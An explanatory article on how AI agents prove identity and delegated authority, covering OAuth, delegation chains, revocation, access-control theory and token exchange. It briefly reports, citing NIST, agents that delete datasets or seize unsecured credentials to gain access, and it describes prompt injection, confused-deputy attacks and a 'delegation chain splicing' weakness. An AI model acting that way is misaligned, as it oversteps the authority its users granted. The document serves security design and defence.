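# Unsolved problems in agent identity: recursive delegation, consent fatigue and trust across security domains

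## How a software agent proves who it is and for whom it acts

Agent identity is the part of computer security that deals with how an AI agent shows an online service what it is, whom it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions on outside services, such as reading a calendar, changing a customer record or paying an invoice. Engineers built most of these services' access controls before such agents existed, for human users and for programs that do the same thing each time they run.

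Identity systems work reasonably well for an agent that serves one person inside one company. Problems arise when agents pass parts of their work to other agents, when a person has to approve so many requests that she stops reading them, and when an agent must act in an organisation that has its own identity system. An ordinary login shows why these problems arise.

### One ordinary login

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. Much of the web handles authorization with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. For example, Ana, who works at firm A, might want her assistant agent P to read her work calendar.

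1. P sends Ana's browser to firm A's authorization server, the system that issues access tokens after checking who asks and what the user permits. The request names P and a scope, which is a label for the kind of access P wants, such as "read calendar". P also makes up a long random string, keeps it, and sends along only a fingerprint computed from it.
2. The authorization server authenticates Ana, usually with a password and a second check on her phone. She enters these on the server's own page, so P never sees them.
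3. The server shows her the consent screen. It names P, describes in a line or two what P wants to do, and offers a button to allow and a button to refuse.
4. If Ana allows the request, the server sends her browser back to P with a short-lived code that works only once.
5. P sends this code straight to the authorization server, together with the random string from the first step. The server computes the fingerprint again and compares. A thief who intercepted the code would not have the string and would get nothing. If the fingerprints match, the server issues an access token, a digital credential that a service accepts as proof that its holder may do certain things.
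6. P presents the token to the calendar service with every request. The calendar service is the resource server: it holds the data and checks the token. If the right server issued the token, the token has not expired and its scope covers the request, the calendar entries come back.

A typical access token is a short signed text that lists its issuer, the user, the program, the service the token is meant for, the scopes and an expiry time. Ana can also withdraw her permission before the token expires, which is called revocation. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, adds a second token that identifies the logged-in user to the program.

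Most access tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who obtains one can use it. In *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says these tokens are often left unprotected in places such as configuration files and logs. It recommends short-lived tokens that work only if the holder can also prove possession of a secret key.

Every check in Ana's login depends on firm A's authorization server. Ana has her account there, P is registered there as a program, and the calendar accepts tokens only from that server. Together they form a trust domain, the set of users, programs and services whose identities one authority vouches for.

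### What the log shows

Ana could skip all six steps. She could type her password into P, or run P on her laptop under her own user account. The calendar's log would then hold an entry like this:

`10:42  user: Ana  action: read calendar  result: allowed`

The entry would look exactly the same if Ana had opened the calendar herself. This is impersonation: the agent acts with the user's credentials, and the service cannot tell the two apart. After the OAuth login the service can record more:

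`10:42  user: Ana  acting party: agent P  action: read calendar  result: allowed`

This is delegation, in which the agent acts for the user and remains identifiable as a separate party. The difference matters most when something has gone wrong. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that with only the first kind of entry, an investigator cannot tell whether the employee acted, an agent acted on her instructions, or the agent took an unexpected route to its goal.

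People choose impersonation because it is quick. In a post based on public comments and talks with companies in the field, NIST describes giving agents personal and company passwords as already common, though it gives no count. It singles out payments and health records, where the parties need non-repudiation, meaning proof of who did something that holds up even if that person later denies it. Companies can give their own agents separate identifiers and credentials, but a shop or an airline that serves the public has little control over what its customers' agents present. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, has only begun to work on credentials that bind an agent to its user.

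### Ana's trip

Ana now gives P the larger job of booking her trip to a conference for under 1,500 euros. P hands the booking to Q, an agent at travel company B. Q pays through R, a payment agent at bank C. Ana, P, Q and R are all principals. A principal is any person, organisation or program that can hold authority and be held to account for using it. The sequence from Ana to R is a delegation chain.

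A conventional booking site would have asked Ana for dates and airports and then shown her a button marked "Pay". *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, the body behind OpenID Connect, calls such clicks "a clear, auditable grant of intent". Ana's one sentence to P is not a clear grant, because it leaves open whether the 1,500 euros include the hotel, whether a non-refundable fare is acceptable and whether P may give her passport number to a company she has never heard of. P has to work out both what she wants and how much authority she has given it. South adds that instructions may arrive as a scanned invoice with a voice command, or as a long email thread forwarded with a short request, which makes the limits of that authority even harder to determine.

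P also chooses its actions while it runs. The developer of an ordinary program can list in advance every service the program will call, and an administrator can grant access to only those services. Nobody can write that list for P. If the conference hotel is full, for example, P may turn to a site for private flats. NIST warns that agents with broad access may try several paths to a goal, accidentally delete whole datasets, or find unsecured credentials and use them to gain more access.

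Ana may set the task on Friday and board a flight, while P waits until Sunday for a cheaper fare. If her access token has expired by then, P needs a way to renew it. South notes that renewal should not give an agent access for longer than it needs, and that somebody must be able to revoke the agent's credentials promptly.

The first of the three problems is recursive delegation, in which an agent passes part of its authority to another agent, which may do the same. Q needs less authority than P, and R needs only enough to make one payment to one airline. Narrowing authority at each step, so that the receiver holds no more than the giver, is called attenuation. The token from the calendar login names only Ana and P, so it cannot record further agents or their narrower authority. If P forwards a token to Q, Q can do everything the token allowed P to do, and the service's log attributes Q's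 actions to P. If R then pays 1,900 euros, an auditor at the bank cannot tell from such a log at which step the limit was lost. An existing extension of OAuth, token exchange, lets a server swap one token for another that can record a further party, but this solves only part of the problem.

Consent fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person is repeatedly asked to approve requests. Ana's trip could produce separate consent screens for her calendar, her passport details, a fare that expires in ten minutes, the cancellation terms and the payment, and her other agents may need approvals too. South expects users to face thousands of such requests and approve them by reflex, and NIST has since given a similar warning. Letting Ana approve everything at the start would avoid the repeated requests but conflict with the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access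 its task requires, because neither Ana nor P yet knows what the task will require.

The third problem is trust across security domains. Firm A's authorization server vouches for Ana and for P, but bank C has no reason to believe it. The bank's services accept tokens only from issuers they already trust, so a token from firm A fails the first check. Federation is an arrangement in which one trust domain accepts identity statements made in another. It lets an employee open an outside service with her work account. For the trip, besides Ana's identity, the bank would need to know that she authorised this payment up to this amount, that P was entitled to pass the job to Q, and, if she cancels on Saturday, that the authority has ended.

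### Protocols between agents and tools

Developers increasingly connect these pieces through shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format that agents use to discover and use outside tools and data sources, such as a calendar or a customer database. Its first design had no authentication, but it now relies on OAuth. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other, so that P can hand a task to Q even though different companies built them. South writes that A2A has wide commercial investment but that MCP is more widely adopted.

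### The OpenID Foundation's white paper

South began the white paper in April 2025 and finished it that October with twenty co-authors, most of them identity professionals. South holds that OAuth 2.1, the current revision of the standard, works well for agents that act within a single trust domain while the user is present, but "may fall short" when agents cross domains, act with great autonomy, keep working after the user has left, or serve several people with different permissions at once.

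The favourable part of this judgement follows from how the login works. When one authorization server knows the user, the agent and the service, it has the information it needs for every check. A company can also reduce the number of consent screens. South recommends that its services leave access decisions to the central server, where an administrator can set one policy to replace many separate approvals by each employee. Firm A could set a policy that lets assistants read calendars, but not one that governs payments at bank C.

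The unfavourable part again rests on an argument from design, and the thousands of requests are a forecast. But South also gives two concrete examples from MCP as it stood in 2025. After an agent authenticates to an MCP server (the program that offers a tool), the server often has to log in to the platform behind it, such as Salesforce or GitHub. MCP had not fully standardised this second login, and developers often wrote their own. So even a link between one agent and one tool can hide a chain of logins. MCP also allowed any program to register itself with a server and receive credentials, which South regards as a critical security flaw because it fills the server with anonymous clients. If anyone can register as "agent P", a log entry with that name is weak evidence of which agent acted.

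The paper lists other open problems besides the three in Ana's trip, including agents that serve a whole team, agents that operate a web browser by sight and so bypass the controls on programmatic access, and vendors that may each invent their own identity system. In a March 2026 reply to a NIST request for information, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the white paper as a call to action. The Foundation attributed the trouble to users and agents expecting fine-grained answers from identity systems whose deployment is still maturing.

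### NIST's project and its design tenets

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds worked examples of good security practice from commercial products. In February 2026 it put out for comment a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which consists largely of questions. Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity must contain, and whether that identity should be permanent or last only for one task. They also ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, renew and revoke its keys. On authorization, they ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf. The remaining questions cover tamper-proof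 logs, how to trace an agent's action back to a human's authorization, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads in order to steer it.

The paper covers only agents inside enterprises, where the organisation can see and control them, and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. In Ana's case, it covers P and the calendar but largely excludes Q and R, which firm A neither runs nor vouches for. None of the listed questions is about an agent that delegates to another agent, or about how many approvals one person can give carefully.

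*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, told an industry conference that standards are normally much more mature when his centre begins such a project, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He also said that respondents disagree on whether to extend existing standards or start afresh, and that more of them favour extending.

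NIST's August post belongs to that larger camp, since it treats most of the trouble as old identity problems at a new scale. A reader from the company Hushmesh objected in the comments that an agent inherits every weakness of the organisation that runs it, from its administrators to its handling of keys, and that whoever accepts the agent accepts those weaknesses too. The reader added that the weaknesses accumulate when agents from several organisations work together. Hushmesh is developing an alternative architecture and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about accumulation applies to bank C, which would depend on the security practices of both A and B.

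Since then NIST has widened the project to include consumer uses and released a summary of the responses. The project is now called NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order prescribes for federal agencies. That same month, according to FedScoop, the centre outlined a first demonstration in software development and operations. One organisation can control most of the parts in that setting, so it is closer to P and the calendar than to the whole trip.

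The most developed statement so far is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), which set out ten principles on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and humans should become involved as the stakes rise. The system that decides what an agent may do should be separate from the agent's own decision-making, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

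The tenets are meant to work together. The summary's example is the confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own authority for a party that lacks it. Q might hold travel company B's right to charge many customers' cards, and a forged message could lead it to charge Ana's card for a stranger's flight. Giving Q an identity would not prevent this, because the charge really would come from Q. Preventing it also requires a record of whom Q is acting for, narrow permissions, and an access decision that follows fixed rules outside the language model. According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet meet every tenet. The project aims to close that gap, and NIST plans to finish with a practice guide based on laboratory builds with commercial products.

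## What theory says about passing authority on

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy describes it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calling his account "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on which language features people used, and wrote them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. SYSX also held the billing records. A user learned the billing file's name and told the compiler to send debugging output there. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler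 had the license, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs were inadequate. The compiler could not refuse file names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse everything in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to that directory. A list of forbidden files would have needed updating whenever anyone added a sensitive file. The code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became unsafe only when someone added the license. Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler choose, for each file, between its own authority and the user's. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some authority had nothing to do with files.

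Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources and could not indicate which one it was using. He recommends capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorise the holder to use it. The user would then pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to pass. Hardy worked for Key Logic, which built its operating system on capabilities, so he had an interest in the remedy, but his diagnosis does not depend on it.

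Agent Q is in the compiler's position. It holds authority from P to book Ana's trip and travel company B's right to change any customer's booking. Suppose P asks Q to attach Ana's itinerary to booking 4711, a stranger's booking whose number P copied from a web page. The booking database checks Q's rights as B's agent and allows the change, although neither Ana nor P had any right to that record. With capabilities, P would pass Q a reference that works only for Ana's booking.

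Tymshare's programmers could specify in the compiler's code which write was for the statistics and which was for the user. Q's language model instead makes this choice anew at each step, based on text that an attacker may have planted. If Q can use both B's broad capability and Ana's narrow one, such text can lead it to use the wrong one. Capabilities would have prevented Hardy's accident, but with an agent, somebody also has to decide which capabilities the model can use during a given task.

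### A notation for acting on someone's behalf

When a payment request reaches bank C, the bank has to work out whose request it is. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) develops a logic for this. Its basic formula, "A says s", means that principal A makes the request or statement s. "A controls s" means that a service trusts A on s, so if A says s, the service acts on it. An access control list for s is a list of principals who control s.

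The central relation is "A speaks for B", written A ⇒ B. It means that anything A says counts as if B had said it, so A has at least all of B's rights. This describes impersonation exactly. If Ana gives P her password, P speaks for Ana, and every service that accepts requests from her will also accept them from P.

Four further expressions describe more complicated requesters:

- B|A, "B quoting A": B says that A says s, with or without A's agreement.
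- B for A: B says that A says s, and A has in fact delegated to B.
- A ∧ B: A and B both make the request, like two people who sign the same cheque.
- A ∨ B: the group whose only members are A and B.

If P sends a signed message that Ana wants her calendar read, the calendar service can establish only that P is quoting Ana. Suppose P also sends a certificate, signed by Ana, naming P as her delegate. If the service trusts Ana to name her delegates, it can combine the two statements and conclude that the request comes from "P for Ana". It then looks for "P for Ana" on its access control list.

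The certificate therefore proves the delegation, but the service still decides what access to grant. Abadi and colleagues give two examples. A file server may refuse a workstation known to be malicious, even though the user has logged on there. It may also let a trusted machine read a file that the user may only execute, because the machine will run the file without showing it to her. In the second example, the machine can read a file that the user cannot, so the logic does not require delegation to attenuate authority.

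Delegations can be nested, so the request that reaches the bank comes from R for (Q for (P for Ana)). Where the brackets go matters. Abadi and colleagues prove that C for (B for A) implies (C for B) for A, but that the reverse does not hold, because in the second form C need not have checked any evidence that B acts for A. An auditor who wants to know whether R verified the earlier delegations or took Q's word for them would need the first form.

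### An agent that answers a whole channel

In Ana's trip, the chain starts with one user. South describes an agent with several users. A chief financial officer lets her agent answer questions in a company chat channel. She is allowed to see salary data, but most members of the channel are not. Because the agent acts with her permissions, it could post the salaries there. South finds no standard method for limiting such an agent to the permissions that all members share.

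The logic makes it easy to see which combination of principals is the right one. Suppose the channel has two members, the financial officer F and Ana, with these rights:

| Requester | Salaries | Budget | Sales plan | Payment that needs both signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F alone | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ana alone | no | yes | yes | no |
| F ∧ Ana | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| What both may do alone | no | yes | no | no |

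Modelling the channel as the joint principal F ∧ Ana would give it too much authority, even though the agent works for both. A joint request includes a request from F, so F ∧ Ana speaks for F and has all her rights. For the same reason it has all of Ana's, and it can also do things that require both of them. Under this model, the channel would show Ana the salaries.

The group F ∨ Ana behaves in the opposite way. Each member speaks for the group, so anything a service permits the group to do, it also permits every member to do. The group's rights therefore cannot exceed those that all its members share. However, a service that used this directly would need an entry for every set of people who might share a channel. It is simpler to check each member separately and post the answer only if every check succeeds.

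This rule has its own drawbacks. Each new member can only shrink the overlap, so in a channel of several hundred people the agent might be able to answer very little. Someone who joins next month may be able to read today's answers, and no check made today would catch that. A right to read a document also may not be enough, because access need not include authority to transmit it, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research. And the overlap is the wrong test for actions. If Ana asks the agent in the channel to book her a room, whether it may do so should depend on her own rights, and the other members' rights matter only for what it posts afterwards.

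### Why narrowing works

Let G₀ be the set of actions that Ana's grant allows P to take, G₁ the set that P passes to Q, G₂ the set that Q passes to R, and so on. Attenuation means that each set lies within the one before it (Gₖ₊₁ ⊆ Gₖ for every k). This guarantees that Gₙ ⊆ G₀ for a chain of any length n.

The proof is by induction. For n = 0, the claim is that G₀ ⊆ G₀, which is true. Now suppose that Gₖ ⊆ G₀ for some k. The next step narrows, so Gₖ₊₁ ⊆ Gₖ, and therefore Gₖ₊₁ ⊆ G₀. By induction, the claim holds for every length.

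In Ana's case, G₀ might contain any travel payment up to 1,500 euros, G₁ any flight payment up to 1,200, and G₂ a payment up to 900 to one airline. Ana has therefore allowed any payment R may make under G₂. This holds however the agents behave, as long as something outside them enforces each inclusion, which certain token formats do cryptographically. But the guarantee depends on G₀ being right. Zhou and Zhang note that some systems use a language model to select the initial permissions, and that cryptography then only stops later agents from widening them. If the model gave P too much, the excess may still reach the end of the chain, even if every later grant stays within the one before it.

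### What the proof leaves out

The sets in the proof contain only the authority passed down the chain. Q's full power is G₁ together with H, the rights it holds as company B's agent, and the induction does not limit H. Hardy's accident involved a right like those in H, since the compiler's license did not come from the user. The bank or the booking system can stop Q from using H in a request made for Ana only if it treats the request as coming from "Q for (P for Ana)" and ignores what Q could do in its own name.

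The proof also deals with actions one at a time. If P gives two sub-agents 1,000 euros each, each has less than the 1,500 that P received, but together they can spend 2,000. Preventing this requires a running total. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that records a session's history and budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one after another. Otherwise, two payments that arrive together could both be approved against the same unspent money.

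Pooling causes trouble even where no money is involved. P might let one sub-agent read Ana's passport details and another write to hotels, so that neither can send the passport details to a hotel. But if the first passes the details to the second, the second can send them. When the two sub-agents also work for different people, their combined rights can exceed what Ana granted. Similarly, where a bank requires two signatures, A ∧ B may be able to make a payment that neither A nor B could make alone. If one agent controls both signers, the second signature adds no protection.

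Finally, an action can fall within every set and still be useless to Ana. R could pay 880 euros for a flight that lands the day after the conference ends, because the permission covers the airline, amount and purpose of payment but not the date. Ana could add the date, but she cannot add every such condition in advance. Zhou and Zhang mention Task Shield, a system that checks whether an action contributes to the user's task, and they treat this as a test of relevance that grants no authority by itself. The induction does not establish whether a flight serves Ana's purpose, which is a matter of judgement.

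### Whether a right can leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) examines who else might eventually obtain a right. It represents a system as a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. The matrix changes through commands, each of which tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, runs a fixed sequence of simple operations. These operations enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object.

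A right leaks when a command enters it into a cell that did not contain it before. Harrison and colleagues ask whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can leak a right. Leaks are not always bad, since people share things on purpose, so they suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix first. Ana would put Q's right to charge her card into the matrix, take out herself and P, and ask whether anyone else could then obtain that right.

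Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every system whether a right can leak. Their proof relies on Turing machines, which are idealised computers with an unlimited tape. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to imitate any such machine with access rights. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape, and ownership rights put the subjects in order. Other rights record the symbol in each cell, the machine's current state and its position. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, so an algorithm that could decide whether rights leak in every system could also decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state.

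For some restricted systems, a program can determine whether a right can leak. If every command performs only a single operation, no command can both create an object and put a right on it. A leaking sequence then needs at most one new subject, which limits the length of the shortest such sequence, so a program can try all sequences up to that length. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the original analysis of how hard this case is. The single-operation limit is too restrictive for most uses, because creating a file and becoming its owner already takes two operations.

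The safety question is also decidable for systems that cannot create subjects or objects, because they have only finitely many possible matrices, but the computation can still be far too slow to be useful. The question remains undecidable even if deleting rights is forbidden, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. Ravi Sandhu studied other restricted models in papers from 1988 and 1992, which appear on the reading list *The safety problem in access control*.

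Agents that start sub-agents keep creating new subjects, so they fall outside the finite case unless somebody caps the number of agents. Harrison and colleagues stress that designers can still prove a particular system safe. The induction above does this for one property, by proving that no agent can receive more than the first grant through the chain, however many agents there are. It leaves open which agents will end up with a share of that grant.

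### Which grants fall when one is withdrawn

If Ana withdraws P's authority, somebody has to decide what happens to the authority P already passed on. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes how System R, an IBM database, solved this problem. Whoever creates a table holds all rights to it at first and can grant them to others, with or without the option to grant them further. The database records the grants as a graph, in which each user is a point and each grant is an arrow with a timestamp.

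Withdrawal is recursive. As Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, summarise the rule, revoking a user's privilege also deletes every grant that the user made, unless other authorizations support it. The rule becomes interesting when two paths lead to the same agent. Suppose Ana has a second assistant, T, and all the grants below concern the same right and include the option to pass it on:

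1. At 10:00 Ana grants the right to P.
2. At 10:05 P grants it to Q.
3. At 10:10 Q grants it to R.
4. At 10:15 Ana grants it to T.
5. At 10:20 T grants it to Q.

At 11:00 Ana withdraws her grant to P. This also cancels P's grant to Q, but Q keeps the right because it still holds it through T. R loses the right because Q's only authority came from P when Q made its grant to R at 10:10, and T's later grant to Q cannot support that grant retroactively. The outcome is the same as if Ana had never granted anything to P. If Ana had granted the right to T, and T had granted it to Q, before 10:10, R would have kept it.

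The timestamps also prevent agents from preserving each other's rights after a withdrawal. Suppose T did not exist and R had granted the right back to Q at 10:12. After the withdrawal, Q could cite R's grant as the source of its right, and R could cite Q's. But R's grant came after Q's and so cannot support it, and both grants lapse.

Purdue University's *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, lecture slides from 2005, describes this mechanism as essentially unchanged in the database systems of the time. People don't always want recursive withdrawal, and Bertino and colleagues add a version that does not cascade. Both versions are useful for agents. If an attacker has taken over P, all the authority P passed on is suspect and should be withdrawn. If firm A is only replacing P with a newer version while Q is halfway through a booking, cancelling Q's authority would do more harm than good.

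A database can apply either rule easily because it holds the whole graph and checks every request, but Ana's grants are spread over firm A, company B and bank C. South calls revocation in such chains largely unsolved because, where agents can narrow their tokens without contacting the issuer, no clear, immediate mechanism carries a withdrawal down the chain. He suggests capping the number of operations each credential allows, which limits the damage done before a withdrawal takes effect. Even a prompt withdrawal may come too late for work in progress. Zhou and Zhang mention sub-agents that continue after the plan has changed, results that remain stored after the right to read their source has ended, and retries of an operation that may already have succeeded.

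### Depth limits, conditions and edge revocation

A depth limit caps how many times agents can pass authority on. With a limit of two, P can delegate to Q and Q to R, but R cannot delegate further. System R's grant option was a simple form of this, since a grantor could forbid any further step. The practical checking algorithm of Abadi and colleagues can have the same effect. It compares the requesting chain link by link with an entry on the access control list and requires both to be the same length, so an entry for "R for Q for P for Ana" does not admit a chain with another agent added. Their notation also allows entries for chains of any length.

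A depth limit is easy to check and keeps chains short enough to audit, but it does not limit breadth, so P could still start a thousand sub-agents at the first step. A tight limit also has a drawback that Abadi and colleagues describe for non-transferable certificates. The user may have to prepare certificates in advance for every collaborator her delegate might need, which is rarely possible when an agent discovers its collaborators as it works.

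Conditional delegation makes authority valid only in certain circumstances. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) treat each delegation as a contract whose terms the system checks when the authority is used. A delegation might expire after ten seconds or be valid only on secure hardware, and an employee might let an agent read her mailbox only inside the company network. Each condition is attached to an edge in the authorization graph, and the edge counts as present only if the condition holds at the time of the check. Authority can therefore lapse without anyone sending a revocation message. Ibrahim and Li add these rules to an organisation's existing permissions, so an action has to satisfy both.

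Formal proofs and speed measurements on large synthetic models are evidence that the design is consistent and can run, but not that organisations can write good conditions. The checks also need current and trustworthy information. Firm A can tell whether P is inside its network, but bank C would have to rely on firm A to tell it. The checks stay computable partly because the graph must not contain cycles and because they determine only whether a request is allowed now, which is much easier than determining whether a right could ever leak.

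Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system with edge revocation, which lets a user withdraw a single delegation (one edge of the graph). An agent that several others share keeps its access as long as at least one independent authorization path remains valid. This is close to the rule of Griffiths and Wade. In the problem of the two assistants, it avoids shutting down Q for every customer when one of them cancels.

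The rule needs care when the paths serve different purposes. If P asked Q to book the conference and T asked Q to book a family holiday, both may have passed on the right to charge Ana's card. When Ana cancels the conference, Q should keep that right only for the holiday. But if the graph records only "may charge Ana's card", Q could still pay for the conference flight with authority that came from T. Each edge therefore has to record the task as well as the right, and the bank has to check which task a payment belongs to.

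## What the standards let a token record about a chain of agents

The induction proof and System R's graph both assume that somebody can see every grant in the chain, but Bank C sees only the token that R presents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and many other internet standards, largely determines what such a token can contain. Its 2020 standard for this purpose, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can trade one token for another. The main example is a front-end service that has to call a back-end service for a user, but an agent that calls another agent can follow the same procedure.

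Suppose for now that P, Q and R are all clients of firm A's authorization server, and that the bank's payment service accepts this server's tokens. This sets aside exchange between organisations, leaving only the question of what the tokens record.

### A single exchange

P holds the access token from Ana's login and wants Q to book her flight. It sends the authorization server a request with these parts:

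```
subject_token   Ana's login token
actor_token     P's own identity token
audience        agent-q
scope           flight_payment
```

The subject token represents Ana, for whom P makes the request. The actor token represents P, which will use the new token. The audience is the service where P intends to use it. The server validates both tokens and, if its policy allows the exchange, returns the new token and usually its lifetime. If the granted scope differs from the one P requested, the response must include the granted scope.

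The issued token consists of claims, which are named fields with values. The `sub` claim (for "subject") identifies Ana, and the `act` claim (for "actor") identifies the agent now acting for her. The `may_act` claim identifies a party allowed to become the actor. If Ana's login token has a `may_act` claim for P, and a thief presents that token with another agent's actor token, the server can see that the names don't match and refuse the request.

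P could also leave out the actor token. According to Jones and colleagues, delegation is then impossible, and the server can issue only an impersonation token, which identifies Ana alone.

### The token at each hop

The job passes from P to the bank in three steps. P obtains a token for Q and sends it with the task. Q exchanges that token for one that R will accept, and R exchanges it again for one that the payment service will accept. The listings below omit signatures and times.

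Ana's login token, which P holds:

```json
{ "iss": "firm-a", "sub": "ana", "client_id": "agent-p",
  "scope": "calendar_read flight_payment hotel_payment",
  "may_act": { "sub": "agent-p" } }
```

The token that P sends to Q:

```json
{ "iss": "firm-a", "sub": "ana", "aud": "agent-q",
  "scope": "flight_payment",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-p" },
  "may_act": { "sub": "agent-q" } }
```

The token that Q sends to R:

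```json
{ "iss": "firm-a", "sub": "ana", "aud": "agent-r",
  "scope": "flight_payment",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-q",
           "act": { "sub": "agent-p" } },
  "may_act": { "sub": "agent-r" } }
```

The token that R presents to the bank:

```json
{ "iss": "firm-a", "sub": "ana", "aud": "bank-payments",
  "scope": "flight_payment",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-r",
           "act": { "sub": "agent-q",
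                    "act": { "sub": "agent-p" } } } }
```

The outermost `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the innermost identifies the earliest. The bank's token therefore corresponds to "R for (Q for (P for Ana))" in the notation of Abadi and colleagues, except that the authorization server alone assembled the chain.

Suppose R pays 1,900 euros and an auditor investigates. She may have only the token that R presented, or also firm A's log of every exchange, if the firm keeps one.

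| Auditor's question | R's token alone | With firm A's log |
|---|---|---|
| For whom did R act? | Ana | Ana |
| Which agents came before R? | P, then Q, on the server's word | The same, with times |
| Which scope did each agent receive? | Only the last one | All of them |
| Did Q pass the job to R? | Only on the server's word | Somebody with Q's credentials requested a token for R |
| At which step did the spending limit disappear? | No answer | No answer |
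| What did P ask Q to do? | No answer | No answer |

The log cannot show where the spending limit disappeared because no token ever contained it. Ana allowed 1,500 euros, P lowered the limit to 1,200 and Q lowered it to 900, but all four tokens express the right to pay for flights with the same string, `flight_payment`, which contains no amount. The number of names can also overstate the number of delegations. If an agent exchanges the same token twice, for instance to change its audience, the server may nest the agent's name twice, although no second delegation took place.

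### What the standard leaves to the server

The record shown in the listings depends on every agent and the server cooperating to keep it. Jones and colleagues make the actor token optional, and even when a client sends one, they let the server decide whether to issue a token that identifies both parties. If R's developers omit the actor token from the last exchange, the bank may receive a token that identifies only Ana, with no record of the earlier steps, and its log will look as if she had paid the airline herself.

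The server also decides whether a new token carries less authority than the old one. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting a token's scope and lifetime to protect against abuse, but the standard doesn't require the server to narrow its authority. Under a permissive policy, P could hand in a token for reading calendars and receive one for making payments, and the exchange would still conform to the standard. The induction proof holds only if something outside the agents enforces each inclusion, which here depends on the policy firm A's administrators have written.

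The bank can make only limited use of the names in the chain. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only" and require the receiving service to base its decision on the current actor and the token's main claims. The bank therefore bases its decision on "R for Ana". If it learns that an attacker controls Q, the standard gives it no way to refuse the payment on the grounds that Q is in the middle of the chain. The logic of Abadi and colleagues would let the bank's access control list distinguish a chain through Q from one through another agent.

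An `act` claim also contains only identifying information. Jones and colleagues explain that an expiry time or an audience has no meaning inside it, so the claim cannot record the conditions under which P engaged Q.

Finally, an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. The old token remains valid unless it was single-use, and if Ana later revokes it, the new one may continue to work. A product can pass revocations on, but the protocol does not require it. Unlike System R, an authorization server that follows the standard need not store a graph of which grants depend on which.

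Most of these gaps are deliberate. Jones and colleagues define a basic request and response, leave the trust model out of scope, and expect more detailed profiles to settle the rest for particular settings. Companies that run all their own services can settle these details through configuration, but agents from different vendors need a shared profile, which most current proposals try to supply.

### Tokens from different chains

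The server in Ana's example validates the subject token and the actor token, but it may not check that they belong together. Suppose Q also handles a booking for another customer, Ben, with a hotel agent called S. Q has obtained S's identity token, perhaps because their platform writes tokens to a shared log. An attacker who controls Q can send the server Ana's token as the subject token and S's token as the actor token. Both have valid signatures and neither has expired, so a server that checks them separately will issue a genuine token under which S acts for Ana, although S has never dealt with her.

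A 27 February 2026 message to the OAuth working group's mailing list calls this "delegation chain splicing" (quoted in a reply by Ayesha, 2026). The message describes a potential weakness in the standard, not an observed attack. The weakness is still awkward for auditors because the false chain carries the server's own valid signature.

The server can prevent this combination by requiring the subject token's audience to match the identity in the actor token. Ana's token has Q as its audience, so the server would combine it only with Q's actor token. The server can also prevent the combination by checking the `may_act` claim, but Jones and colleagues describe that check as a possible use of the claim and do not require it.

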